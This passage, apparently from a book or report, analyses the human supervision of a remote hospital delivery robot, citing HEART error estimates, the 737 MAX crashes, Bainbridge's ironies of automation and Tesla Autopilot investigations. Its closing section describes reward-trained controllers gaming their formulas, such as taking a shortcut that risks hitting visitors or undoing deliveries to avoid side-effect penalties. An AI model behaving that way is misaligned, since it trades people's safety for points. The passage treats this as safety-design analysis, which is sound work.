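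Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, searched about 25,000 papers and abstracts for evidence on the factors. Only 180 papers met their criteria, which included at least ten participants per condition and usable counts of errors. They report that time pressure does make errors about 11 times as likely. They kept 32 of the 38 original factors, including a poor signal. But they kept a factor either because new studies supported it or because none contradicted it, and they don't say which reason applied to the poor signal.

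Three changes to the error factors matter for a remote desk. The factor for displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings rose from 1.2 to 3. Distraction is a new factor, of up to 4. Time of day is also new, with a factor of 2.4 between people's best hour, around four in the afternoon, and their worst, around three in the morning.

An analyst could add both of these to the example. At three in the morning, with a weight of 0.5 for distraction, the error probability is 0.11 × 2.4 × 2.5, or about 0.68. It's hard to believe that a working operator would miss two people out of three. Double counting, which Bell and Holroyd list among HEART's weaknesses, may be part of the problem. The other seven robots cause both the time shortage and the distraction, so the calculation counts their effect twice.

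The formula can produce probabilities above 1. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives a base rate of 0.16 for a complex task that requires a high level of comprehension and skill. Maximum time pressure would raise that to 1.76, so HEART's users cap the result at 1. The result is therefore better understood as a score that behaves like a probability when it is small.

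### Do the predictions come true?

Bell and Holroyd describe the best-known test of these methods, a 1997 study in which Barry Kirwan and colleagues had 30 practitioners each estimate the error rates for 30 tasks. Only the researchers knew the true rates. Ten practitioners used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a faster method from the nuclear industry. The estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true rates, and no method did better than the others. The researchers judged all three reasonably accurate, though they thought practitioners could apply them more consistently.

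A correlation shows that the practitioners tended to give higher estimates to tasks that people get wrong more often, but not that the estimates were close to the true error rates. Someone who estimated every rate at ten times its true value would still have a perfect correlation.

Two later studies compared predictions with the performance of real crews handling simulated accidents in full-scale nuclear plant simulators. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) reports on both, including comparisons between analysts who used the same method. In the American study, nine teams made predictions, and several methods had two teams each. This design can separate a method's faults from those of the analysts using it, if there are enough teams.

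Bell and Williams cite the international study among those that support HEART, and write that such studies found its results broadly consistent with known data and its insights equivalent to those of more complicated methods. Williams invented HEART, so he is not a neutral judge. The Energy Institute says that nobody has conclusively validated any of the methods. A trained nuclear crew with written procedures is also a poor model for one person watching eight robots.

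Two analysts can also get very different answers for the same task, as Bell and Holroyd point out. If a second analyst classed the "resume" decision as a complex task, with HPOG's base rate of 0.16, and kept everything else the same, the result would be 0.91 instead of 0.11. Even a single analyst's answer covers a wide range. Bell and Holroyd's own worked example also comes to 0.11, for a different task, and they put its likely range at 0.07 to 0.58. (Applying the same factors to their range for the base rate gives about 0.03 to 0.33, so the published range may contain a slip.)

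### Ranking designs with doubtful numbers

The methods are easier to defend as a way to compare designs. Suppose the hospital can afford to halve the number of robots per operator, which would remove the time shortage, or to buy cameras that give a perfect picture. HEART gives these results:

| Design | Calculation | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Current desk | 0.02 × 3 × 1.9 | 0.11 |
| Better cameras | 0.02 × 3 | 0.06 |
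| Fewer robots per operator | 0.02 × 1.9 | 0.04 |

If the true base rate is 0.002, all three results are ten times too high, but their order stays the same. This is why the Energy Institute can call the number only a best estimate and still say the analysis helps managers concentrate on the conditions with the most influence.

The ranking could still be wrong, because it depends on the weights. If the analyst had given the poor signal a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1, its bracket would have been 3.7, and the cameras would have been the better purchase. A designer should therefore try several plausible weights and trust the ranking only if it stays the same. The multiplication also leaves out interactions between factors. The Energy Institute expects a combination such as inexperience and time pressure to do more harm than the separate factors suggest.

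Using the result as a probability is much harder to defend. French et al. (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, object that no method yet combines what researchers know about how individuals, teams and organisations behave. The 0.11 for the remote desk, for example, does not account for a manager who praises the operator with the shortest queue. After the accident at the Buncefield fuel depot in Britain, the country's safety regulator commissioned a review of 15 risk studies, which repeatedly found that analysts had copied error probabilities from tables without asking whether they suited the site. People come to treat such numbers as measurements once they appear in a report.

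A risk calculation sometimes still has to include a figure for operator error. The Energy Institute quotes a rule from IEC 61511, a safety standard for the process industries, that can help check that figure. If a designer claims that an operator's response to an alarm reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten, the whole chain of sensor, alarm, person and equipment has to meet the standard's requirements for a safety system. An operator who errs 11 per cent of the time reduces the risk by a factor of nine at most, even if the camera and the network never fail.

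Examples of THERP or HEART applied to people who supervise robots are hard to find. The closest recent work concerns uncrewed ships. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) discusses THERP as a source of numbers for wider risk assessments, alongside a method developed for reviewing control rooms. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) reviews 100 studies and finds that researchers commonly identify remote operators' errors with STPA and similar methods, combined with models of how people think. This approach gives designers a list of errors without estimating how often each occurs.

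*InSight-R* (2025) proposes ways to measure how far a control screen conflicts with what its user expects, so that analysts rely less on judgement when they adjust an error rate. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a paper on robots that handle nuclear material in sealed boxes, questions the habit of quoting 95 per cent as the human success rate for a task. People also recover from errors, and how well they do depends on the task and the kind of error.

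For the hospital robot, the designer can measure the error rate directly. Engineers could stage 200 stops, spread over ordinary shifts, in which the camera picture shows a person beside a robot whose wheels are locked. If the operators press "resume" in 20 of them, the true rate for such stops probably lies between 6 and 15 per cent. This estimate is more precise than one from HEART, and it comes from the robot's actual operators working at their usual desk.

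### The pilots Boeing assumed

A staged test is useful only if it reproduces what the operator will face. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after take-off, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what the pilots did with what Boeing had assumed they would do.

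The controller involved, MCAS, followed written rules. The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier models and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

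On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS commanded nose-down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered each command, but only partly for the last few.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with ordinary control movements, trim away the extra force at once, and follow the procedure they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Because of them, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The class determined how strict the design requirements were.

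Boeing also tested pilots' reactions in a simulator. Its engineers moved the simulated stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so the test left out the sensor's other effects. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Those pilots had to deal with several symptoms that pointed to different procedures, instead of the one clear symptom in the simulator. Leaving out the other symptoms was equivalent to giving the worst conditions a weight of zero in HEART.

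A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. He reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew also worked through three checklists. Trained pilots could therefore find the remedy Boeing relied on, but this crew did not find it at once.

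In November 2018 the FAA had the flight manual revised to describe the repeated nose-down movements and tell pilots to leave the switches in cutout. MCAS still relied on a single sensor and could still repeat its command. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the column. The flight recorder shows the electric trim working again about half a minute before the crash, which suggests that the switches were no longer in cutout. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

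None of the three crews reacted as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB says that experts generally expect designers to limit the consequences of any human error. This applies even if the crews' responses count as pilot error because the procedure was in the manual and one crew had managed to use it. The NTSB also notes that the regulator and the industry had known for years that no method was available for estimating the probability of human error with a particular aircraft design. A joint study had reported this in 2002.

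The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said the FAA should require manufacturers that assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly to consider every alert that could accompany the fault, on the 737 MAX and on other airliners. Where pilots may respond differently, manufacturers should have to improve the design, procedures or training. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA tell foreign regulators about the problem, and that it develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. Finally, it recommended that the FAA set standards for systems that show pilots which action comes first, then require those systems.

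If the scanner on robot 3 fails, the screen at the remote desk may show "scanner fault", "obstacle" and "delivery late" together while robot 7 is delaying a lift. A test that shows the operator only "obstacle" would repeat Boeing's error.

### Why a second checker doesn't square the error rate

A hospital worried about an error rate of 0.11 might ask a second person to approve every "resume". If the two people erred independently, the probability that both would miss someone would be 0.11 × 0.11, or about 0.012, a ninefold improvement.

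Two checkers' errors are unlikely to be independent if they look at the same screen. Take 1,000 stops with a person beside the robot, of which the operator misses 114. Suppose that in 60 of these the person is outside the camera's view. The second checker will miss all 60 too. In the other 940 stops the person is visible, and the operator misses 54 of them, or 5.7 per cent. If the second checker has the same miss rate and errs independently in those stops, he misses about three of the 54. Both checkers therefore miss about 63 stops, nearly five times the 13 expected from squaring the operator's overall miss rate.

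The people involved are another source of dependence. The Energy Institute describes a busy supervisor who thinks highly of a technician, assumes the work is done and doesn't check it properly. On the ships in the 2025 review, the remote operator consults a group leader before carrying out a plan. If the operator first says "it's only a laundry bag", the leader may well see one too. The operator may also look less carefully when someone else will check. Bell and Williams raised HEART's factor for each unnecessary extra team member from 1.03 to 1.2, though the only new evidence was a study in which people failed their driving test more often with another candidate in the car.

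HEART cannot model dependence between errors, but THERP can. SPAR-H, a simpler method that uses THERP's dependence model, rates the dependence between two actions as zero, low, moderate, high or complete, according to whether they share the same people, time, place and cues. Two people at one desk who look at the same picture a few seconds apart share nearly all of these except the person.

A second check is more useful when it uses different information from the first. A nurse standing in the corridor can see the wheelchair that the camera misses. A scanner at footrest height can also detect it, and what people have said about the laundry bag doesn't affect the scanner's reading.

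## Deciding what to leave to the operator

Before asking how often the operator will get a task wrong, the designer should ask whether a person at that desk can do it at all. Can the operator see the problem, understand it, act before anyone gets hurt, and stay ready for it when it hardly ever happens? If the answer to any of these is no, the designer should give the task to the machine or change the task. For the hospital robot, the answers might look like this:

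| Task | See it? | Understand it? | Act in time? | Stay ready? | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a moving robot before it touches someone | Only if the right camera is open | Usually | No | No, because it is rare | The machine |
| Notice that a scanner has failed | No, the picture looks normal | – | – | No | The machine, by testing itself |
| Decide whether a stopped robot may go on | Yes, with the right picture | Usually | Yes, the robot is standing still | Yes, it comes up 24 times a day | The operator, but the scanner can still block the move |
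| Find a way round a closed corridor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The operator |
| Get help for a patient who has fallen near the robot | If an alert opens the camera | Yes, probably better than the network | Yes | Only with drills | The operator |

The first row depends on a time budget. Suppose the operator needs two seconds to notice an alert, three to open the camera and work out what is happening, and one to press "stop" and get the command to the robot. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s travels 7.2 m in those six seconds, before it starts to brake. The girl who jumps out of the doorway is 60 cm away, so the robot reaches her in half a second.

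Even an operator who watched a single robot all day and reacted in a second and a half would be too slow, because the robot would travel 1.8 m in that time. A six-second response would protect the girl only if the robot moved at 0.1 m/s, and it would then take more than eight minutes to cover a 50 m corridor. The operator therefore cannot be the safeguard against contact, and the risk calculation should give no credit for operator intervention.

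The same six seconds do little harm when the robot is standing still, so a designer can often have it stop by itself, ask its question and wait. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. When a failure unfolds within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. She says nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A corridor robot is an easy case by this standard because, unlike an aircraft, it can usually stop.

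### Watching a machine that works

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could think how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

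Bainbridge's evidence on monitoring came from vigilance experiments. In the best known of these, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor it, and somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

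Automation complacency is a related problem, but it comes from experience with a particular machine. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested it in 1993 with volunteers in a simple flight simulator. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system had been steadily reliable caught far fewer of the faults it missed than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught most of the missed faults with either system.

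The operator at the remote desk faces both conditions that produced complacency: a consistently reliable machine and other work to do. Giving the operator a single robot would remove the other work but leave long stretches in which nothing happens, as in Mackworth's experiment.

Taking over is also difficult because skill fades without practice. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After enough time spent watching, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong and the job is harder than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, Bainbridge adds, but an operator who takes over suddenly has no time to do this.

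In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of car drivers and found that they took an average of about 2.7 seconds to respond, though averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and less time if the warning came as a sound or vibration. These times cover only the driver's first response, which may be the wrong one. The drivers were also sitting in the car, facing the road.

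Tesla's "actually smart summon" is closer to the remote desk. It lets an owner move an empty car around a car park from a phone while supervising it continuously. NHTSA closed an investigation into it in April 2026, after finding mostly minor damage and no reported injuries. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, the cars often hit parked cars, garage doors or gates early in a session, when the user's view or awareness of the surroundings was limited. The hospital's operator also starts a new session each time a new robot calls. Tesla responded by improving how the car detects obstacles and blocked cameras, which helps even if the user isn't looking.

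Bainbridge suggests that operators maintain their skills by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, by using a simulator. She notes that frequent alarms also give them practice without extra training. Operators make the "resume" decision often enough to stay familiar with it, but they might encounter a patient on the floor only once a year, so the hospital would have to stage that situation for practice. Operators may therefore need the most training on the machines that fail least often.

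Minimising the operator's role would be a mistake. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, objects that the field treats the variability of human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, although few of the field's own solutions would work without that variability. For example, an operator who opens a camera to check for obstacles may notice that the man leaning on the robot looks grey and is sweating, and call a nurse, which no one trained the network to do. This supports giving operators tasks that need judgement, but it does not justify making them stare at a corridor.

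### Autopilot and its drivers

Tesla's Autopilot has been a very large test of Bainbridge's argument. It combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The industry classes it as Level 2, which means the driver has to supervise it constantly and be ready to take over at any moment.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes. Its early findings suggested that driver inattention was a problem. The emergency vehicles were visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*. In 11 crashes the drivers took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, although the data showed their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 11 cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the collision, and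 four never gave one.

The full review covered 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that investigators studied 446 in detail, using video, data logs and crash recorders, and relied mainly on Tesla's accounts for the other 510. In 211 crashes the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, an object or a person in its path, and 14 people died.

For 109 of these frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view:

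| Hazard in view before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

More than half of the drivers had at least five seconds to respond, well over the average takeover time in the experiments. But most of those experiments measured the time from a warning, and these drivers often got none. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. One crash, in North Carolina in March 2023, seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. An attentive driver could have seen both the child and the bus.

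These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for paying attention. The system checked mainly for hands on the wheel, and a driver can keep a hand there while looking at a phone.

Other drivers apparently misunderstood what the car was doing. In 55 crashes, the driver seems to have accidentally switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel a little too hard, while the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane, and in 43 cases it crashed within five seconds. Telling those drivers to watch the road would not have let them know that Autosteer was off.

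The review has limits. Of the 956 crashes, the investigators set aside 377 because the data were inconclusive, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot wasn't fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. Someone reviewing a video also knows that a crash is coming and where to look, so a hazard may have been harder to spot from the driver's seat. And because the review covered only crashes that happened, it can't show how many crashes attentive drivers prevented, or whether Teslas crash more often with Autopilot on.

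NHTSA concedes that the crash rate is uncertain, partly because Tesla's cars mostly transmit data on crashes that set off air bags or similar devices, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police set off an air bag. For a designer, the rate matters less than the fact that the drivers in these crashes did not work as a safeguard when one was needed.

NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among Level 2 systems because Autopilot operated in many situations but did little to keep the driver involved. If the driver nudged the wheel, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The name "Autopilot" also suggested that the car could drive itself. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* concludes that this mismatch produced "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do, and that the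 gap led to foreseeable misuse.

Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but voluntarily carried out a recall, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). It said in the December 2023 recall filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. Tesla's terms make the driver responsible for the car, which is partly fair, since drivers had agreed to supervise and many of them evidently didn't. But the same evidence shows that Tesla could expect this behaviour, and under ISO's approach to foreseeable misuse, the designer has to deal with it.

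The recall covered 2,031,220 cars. A software update made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified how drivers switch Autosteer on and off, added checks on where they used it, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla had updated about 99 per cent of the cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but this is not evidence that the update works.

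NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a query into the remedy the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes and preliminary tests of updated cars. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that a driver could easily reverse it. In one test, the agency covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began between updated and older software, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Digital Trends' timeline, which runs to October 2026, gives no outcome for the query.

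### The newer investigations

Most of the attention has since moved to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable Tesla system that also drives on city streets. It is still Level 2, so the driver has the same duty. Findings about Autopilot don't automatically apply to FSD, because it is a different product and since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

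NHTSA's largest FSD investigation, which began in October 2024, concerns poor visibility. In March 2026 it became an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall, and covered about 3.2 million cars. By then the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, one fatal, and was examining six more. NHTSA (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect that glare, dust or similar conditions had impaired its cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. The system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

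These drivers were in a different position from someone who ignores a visible fire engine. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA told Tesla that the drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to step in. Even an attentive driver can't easily tell what a camera behind the windscreen is missing. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

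A second investigation, opened in October 2025, covers traffic violations such as running red lights and crossing into oncoming lanes. Electrek counted 58 incidents in it by March 2026 and mentions a separate inquiry into how Tesla reports crashes.

Crashes have continued. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was running. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in federal filings that list one of the two systems as engaged. These entries don't show what caused the crashes, and redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

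Regulators elsewhere have pushed for closer monitoring. In August 2026 Tesla recalled 2.74 million cars in China to update their attention monitoring, according to Mint's *Tesla to recall 2.98 million China-made, imported EVs*. Late in the year the Dutch vehicle authority approved a stricter version of the system for Europe, with earlier warnings and a hands-on rule above 130 km/h. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* adds that Tesla had recently relaxed its reminders to American drivers. If Tesla published comparable crash data for both versions, the data would give some idea of the effect of stricter monitoring, though roads and drivers also differ.

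### What the remedies cost

A hospital can apply the same kinds of remedy to its remote desk, along with some that Tesla can't use.

**Attention monitoring** is cheap to install, but staff may resent the camera. According to Tesla's manual, the cabin monitoring in its cars won't activate in poor light, with the camera covered, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes, and some owners have reportedly fooled it with dolls' heads. Monitoring would work better at a desk, where the hospital can at least control the lighting. But an operator looking at the screen may be watching robot 7 while robot 3 is in trouble. And if attention fades after half an hour, the remedy is a break or a change of task, so the hospital also has to pay someone to cover.

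**Lockout** means suspending an operator who repeatedly fails to pay attention. Teslarati reports that the recalled Teslas do this, and the driver then has to steer without help. Locking out the remote operator at three in the morning leaves eight robots without an operator, so the hospital needs a reserve operator or robots that can wait where they won't cause harm. There is little evidence on how well lockout works. Tesla introduced it together with several other changes, so crashes in the updated cars can't show the effect of any one change.

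Confirmation steps take little time, since five extra seconds at each of 24 stops adds up to two minutes a day. But an operator who confirms the same thing 24 times a day soon does it without looking, like Bainbridge's log-keepers. It is better to ask a question the operator can answer only by looking, such as which side of the robot the obstacle is on.

The hospital could also mix in staged pictures with known answers. Bainbridge warns against artificially making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A staged picture of a robot that has correctly stopped for a wheelchair avoids that problem.

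Giving each operator fewer machines is the expensive remedy. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people. Cutting the load from eight robots per operator to four means adding a second desk and five more salaries.

The benefit of giving each operator four robots instead of eight depends on the time of day. Suppose half of the 24 daily stops come in two busy hours and each takes two minutes to handle. During those hours, the chance that another robot stops while the operator is busy is about 18 per cent with eight robots and 10 per cent with four. For the rest of the day, an operator with eight robots gets a call less than once every hour and a half, and halving the number of robots would only make the job duller. Adding a second operator for just the two busy hours would require 14 staff hours a week instead of 168 and bring most of the benefit.

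With a cautious default, the robot stays where it is if the operator doesn't answer or isn't sure. This causes delay and some work for the ward. If six stops a day end this way and each takes a nurse three minutes to sort out, that is 18 minutes of nursing time a day. The robot also has to wait somewhere other than a doorway.

The case for this default rests more on reasoning than on trials, but it's the only one of the five that still protects people when the operator is asleep. In the frontal Autopilot crashes, the car had the opposite default. It had not reacted to the hazard, and it kept going unless the driver acted. The hospital should start with the cautious default and the extra operator at busy times. Monitoring and lockout can support these measures but not replace them.

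### Who takes the blame

When a supervised machine hurts someone, the supervisor is usually the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator of an automated system absorbs the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the system and its makers, despite having had little control over what happened. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. In a later case that fits the pattern, the test driver in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charge.

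Unfairness to the operator is only part of the problem, because a manufacturer that escapes the blame has less reason to change the design.

The opposing view is that some duties have to stay with a person. After the Fairfield crash, the California Highway Patrol said that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility. One practical argument for this is that drivers who could always blame the car would have less reason to watch the road. Patients may also want someone at the hospital who can answer for a decision that affected them. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. But the hospital could create a crumple zone if it employs a person mainly to reassure the public and gives that person no real means of preventing harm.

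Sometimes the operator did have control. A Tesla in Texas crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Elish's argument doesn't excuse that driver, though a designer might still ask why the car accepted that input.

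A court can also hold both the driver and the manufacturer responsible for a crash. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019 and the driver responsible for the rest. Tesla's share, with punitive damages, came to about $243 million, and a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The jury's percentages don't measure how much each party caused the crash.

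Both sides could accept that a duty is fair only if the person given it can carry it out. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that at least one person who designs or uses a system should understand what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects. That person may be an engineer or a manager rather than the operator on shift.

The hospital can fairly hold the operator responsible for restarting a robot after seeing a clear picture of a person beside it, or for ignoring a patient on the floor. The operator needs the authority to take a robot out of service when something looks wrong, without being reprimanded for late deliveries. But if the job description says that the operator "ensures that robots do not touch anyone", the hospital should delete that line, because nobody who is six seconds behind a moving robot can do that.

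## Why a learned controller's behaviour toward people is hard to predict

The operator is too slow to prevent contact, so the designer needs to know in advance how the controller will behave near each kind of person in the corridor. This is hard to predict with a trained network, partly because of how training works and partly because the people around the robot keep changing what they do.

### Gaps in the training data

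A reviewer can search a written specification for the word "wheelchair" and find that it is missing. A learned controller's closest equivalent to a specification is its training data, which may include recordings of many people but nothing to indicate that wheelchair users are absent.

A high training score can also hide the gap. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) explains that most vision-language-action models learn by imitation. The training score measures how well the network matches the demonstrators, averaged over all recorded moments. If the hospital robot's recordings contain a million moments, 200 of them with a wheelchair user nearby, a network that does the wrong thing in all 200 can still match the demonstrators 99.98 per cent of the time. If the recordings contain no wheelchair users, a network that would do the wrong thing near one can still score 100 per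 cent.

A developer could look for the gap by counting examples, but only if the recordings have the right labels. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) point out in *PMMA* that the main driving datasets don't distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who don't. Standard datasets also lack age labels, according to *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which describes a detector for young pedestrians. A detector could miss every wheelchair user in such a dataset, and its test report would show only a slightly lower score for pedestrians.

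Liu and colleagues made their own dataset, with over 28,000 images and nine categories that include people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. Their volunteers were graduate students who acted the parts, so the images may not show how someone moves after ten years in a wheelchair. Liu and colleagues also mention an older set of about 17,000 images taken in a hospital, which would suit the delivery robot better.

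The hospital robot's designer can have someone count how often each kind of person listed in the operating conditions appears in the recordings. The count would show that barefoot patients are missing, provided they are on the list. It wouldn't show what the network has learned about the people who do appear.

### Points for the delivery and none for the visitor

With reinforcement learning, a reviewer can at least read the formula that awards points, but the formula often covers only the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) warns that such a formula implicitly treats everything it leaves out as unimportant. In the paper's example, a robot that earns points only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path.

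Suppose the hospital robot earns 1 point for a delivery, and a short cut through a waiting area saves time worth another 0.1. The short cut carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of contact with someone. If the formula doesn't mention contact, the short cut is pure gain. If the designer subtracts a penalty P for each contact, the average gain from the short cut is:

0.1 − P/1,000

This is positive for any penalty below 100. A penalty of 50 cancels the reward from 50 deliveries, but the short cut still gains 0.05 points on average, so training will favour it. If the fleet has 100 chances a day to take the short cut, it will hit someone about every ten days.

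The designer also has to know the chance of contact. If simulated visitors step aside more reliably than real ones, contact might happen only once in 10,000 simulated trips, and the break-even penalty would rise to 1,000. A designer who had chosen 500, thinking it was five times what was needed, would get a robot that takes the short cut.

The designer also can't just choose a huge penalty. With a penalty of 10,000 points, a delivery with a 1 in 5,000 chance of contact loses 2 points on average and gains 1, so the robot scores highest by staying parked. And if the formula relies on the bumper to detect contact, the robot can brush past people with its arm without penalty.

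Imitation learning has a similar problem, even though it doesn't reward speed. Unless the developer weights some moments more heavily, a 10 cm steering error counts the same beside a wall as beside a patient.

### Penalising side effects in general

The designer can penalise contact with people because it is an obvious harm. Amodei and colleagues asked whether a formula could also cover harms that nobody has thought of, by subtracting points for any unnecessary change to the surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the idea as:

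points = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much that matters. They calculate d by averaging, over every possible state of the world, how much harder the robot's actions have made that state to reach. In a simple version with 100 possible states, pushing a box into a corner where nothing can retrieve it might put 40 of them out of reach, making d 0.4. Pushing it along a wall might leave d close to 0. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) instead measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve a range of other goals.

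The baseline is harder to choose. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with toy worlds made of squares, in which a program learned to move about under different penalties. Each obvious baseline rewards some kind of bad behaviour:

| Baseline | Behaviour it can reward in the examples | A hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Taking sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it | Keeping a patient from eating lunch, since an eaten lunch is an irreversible change |
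| The world as it would be if the robot had never acted | Saving a vase from falling off a belt, collecting the points, then putting it back | Delivering a medicine and then removing it, since without the robot the patient would have had none |
| The world as it would be if the robot had skipped only its last action | Leaving a front door open, so that the wind knocks over a vase | Leaving a fire door open |

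*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) provides the last example. If the penalty includes delayed effects, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door does not undo that penalty, so the robot has no reason to close it.

Lindner and colleagues point out that these baselines assume doing nothing is safe, a problem that matters more for a machine in motion. A car on a motorway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. Similarly, if "nothing" means sending no new command, a robot already rolling towards a visitor in a corridor will keep going and hit her. The baseline then includes the collision, so the penalty for it is zero. A designer could use a protective stop as the baseline instead, but a stopped robot can block a doorway during a cardiac arrest.

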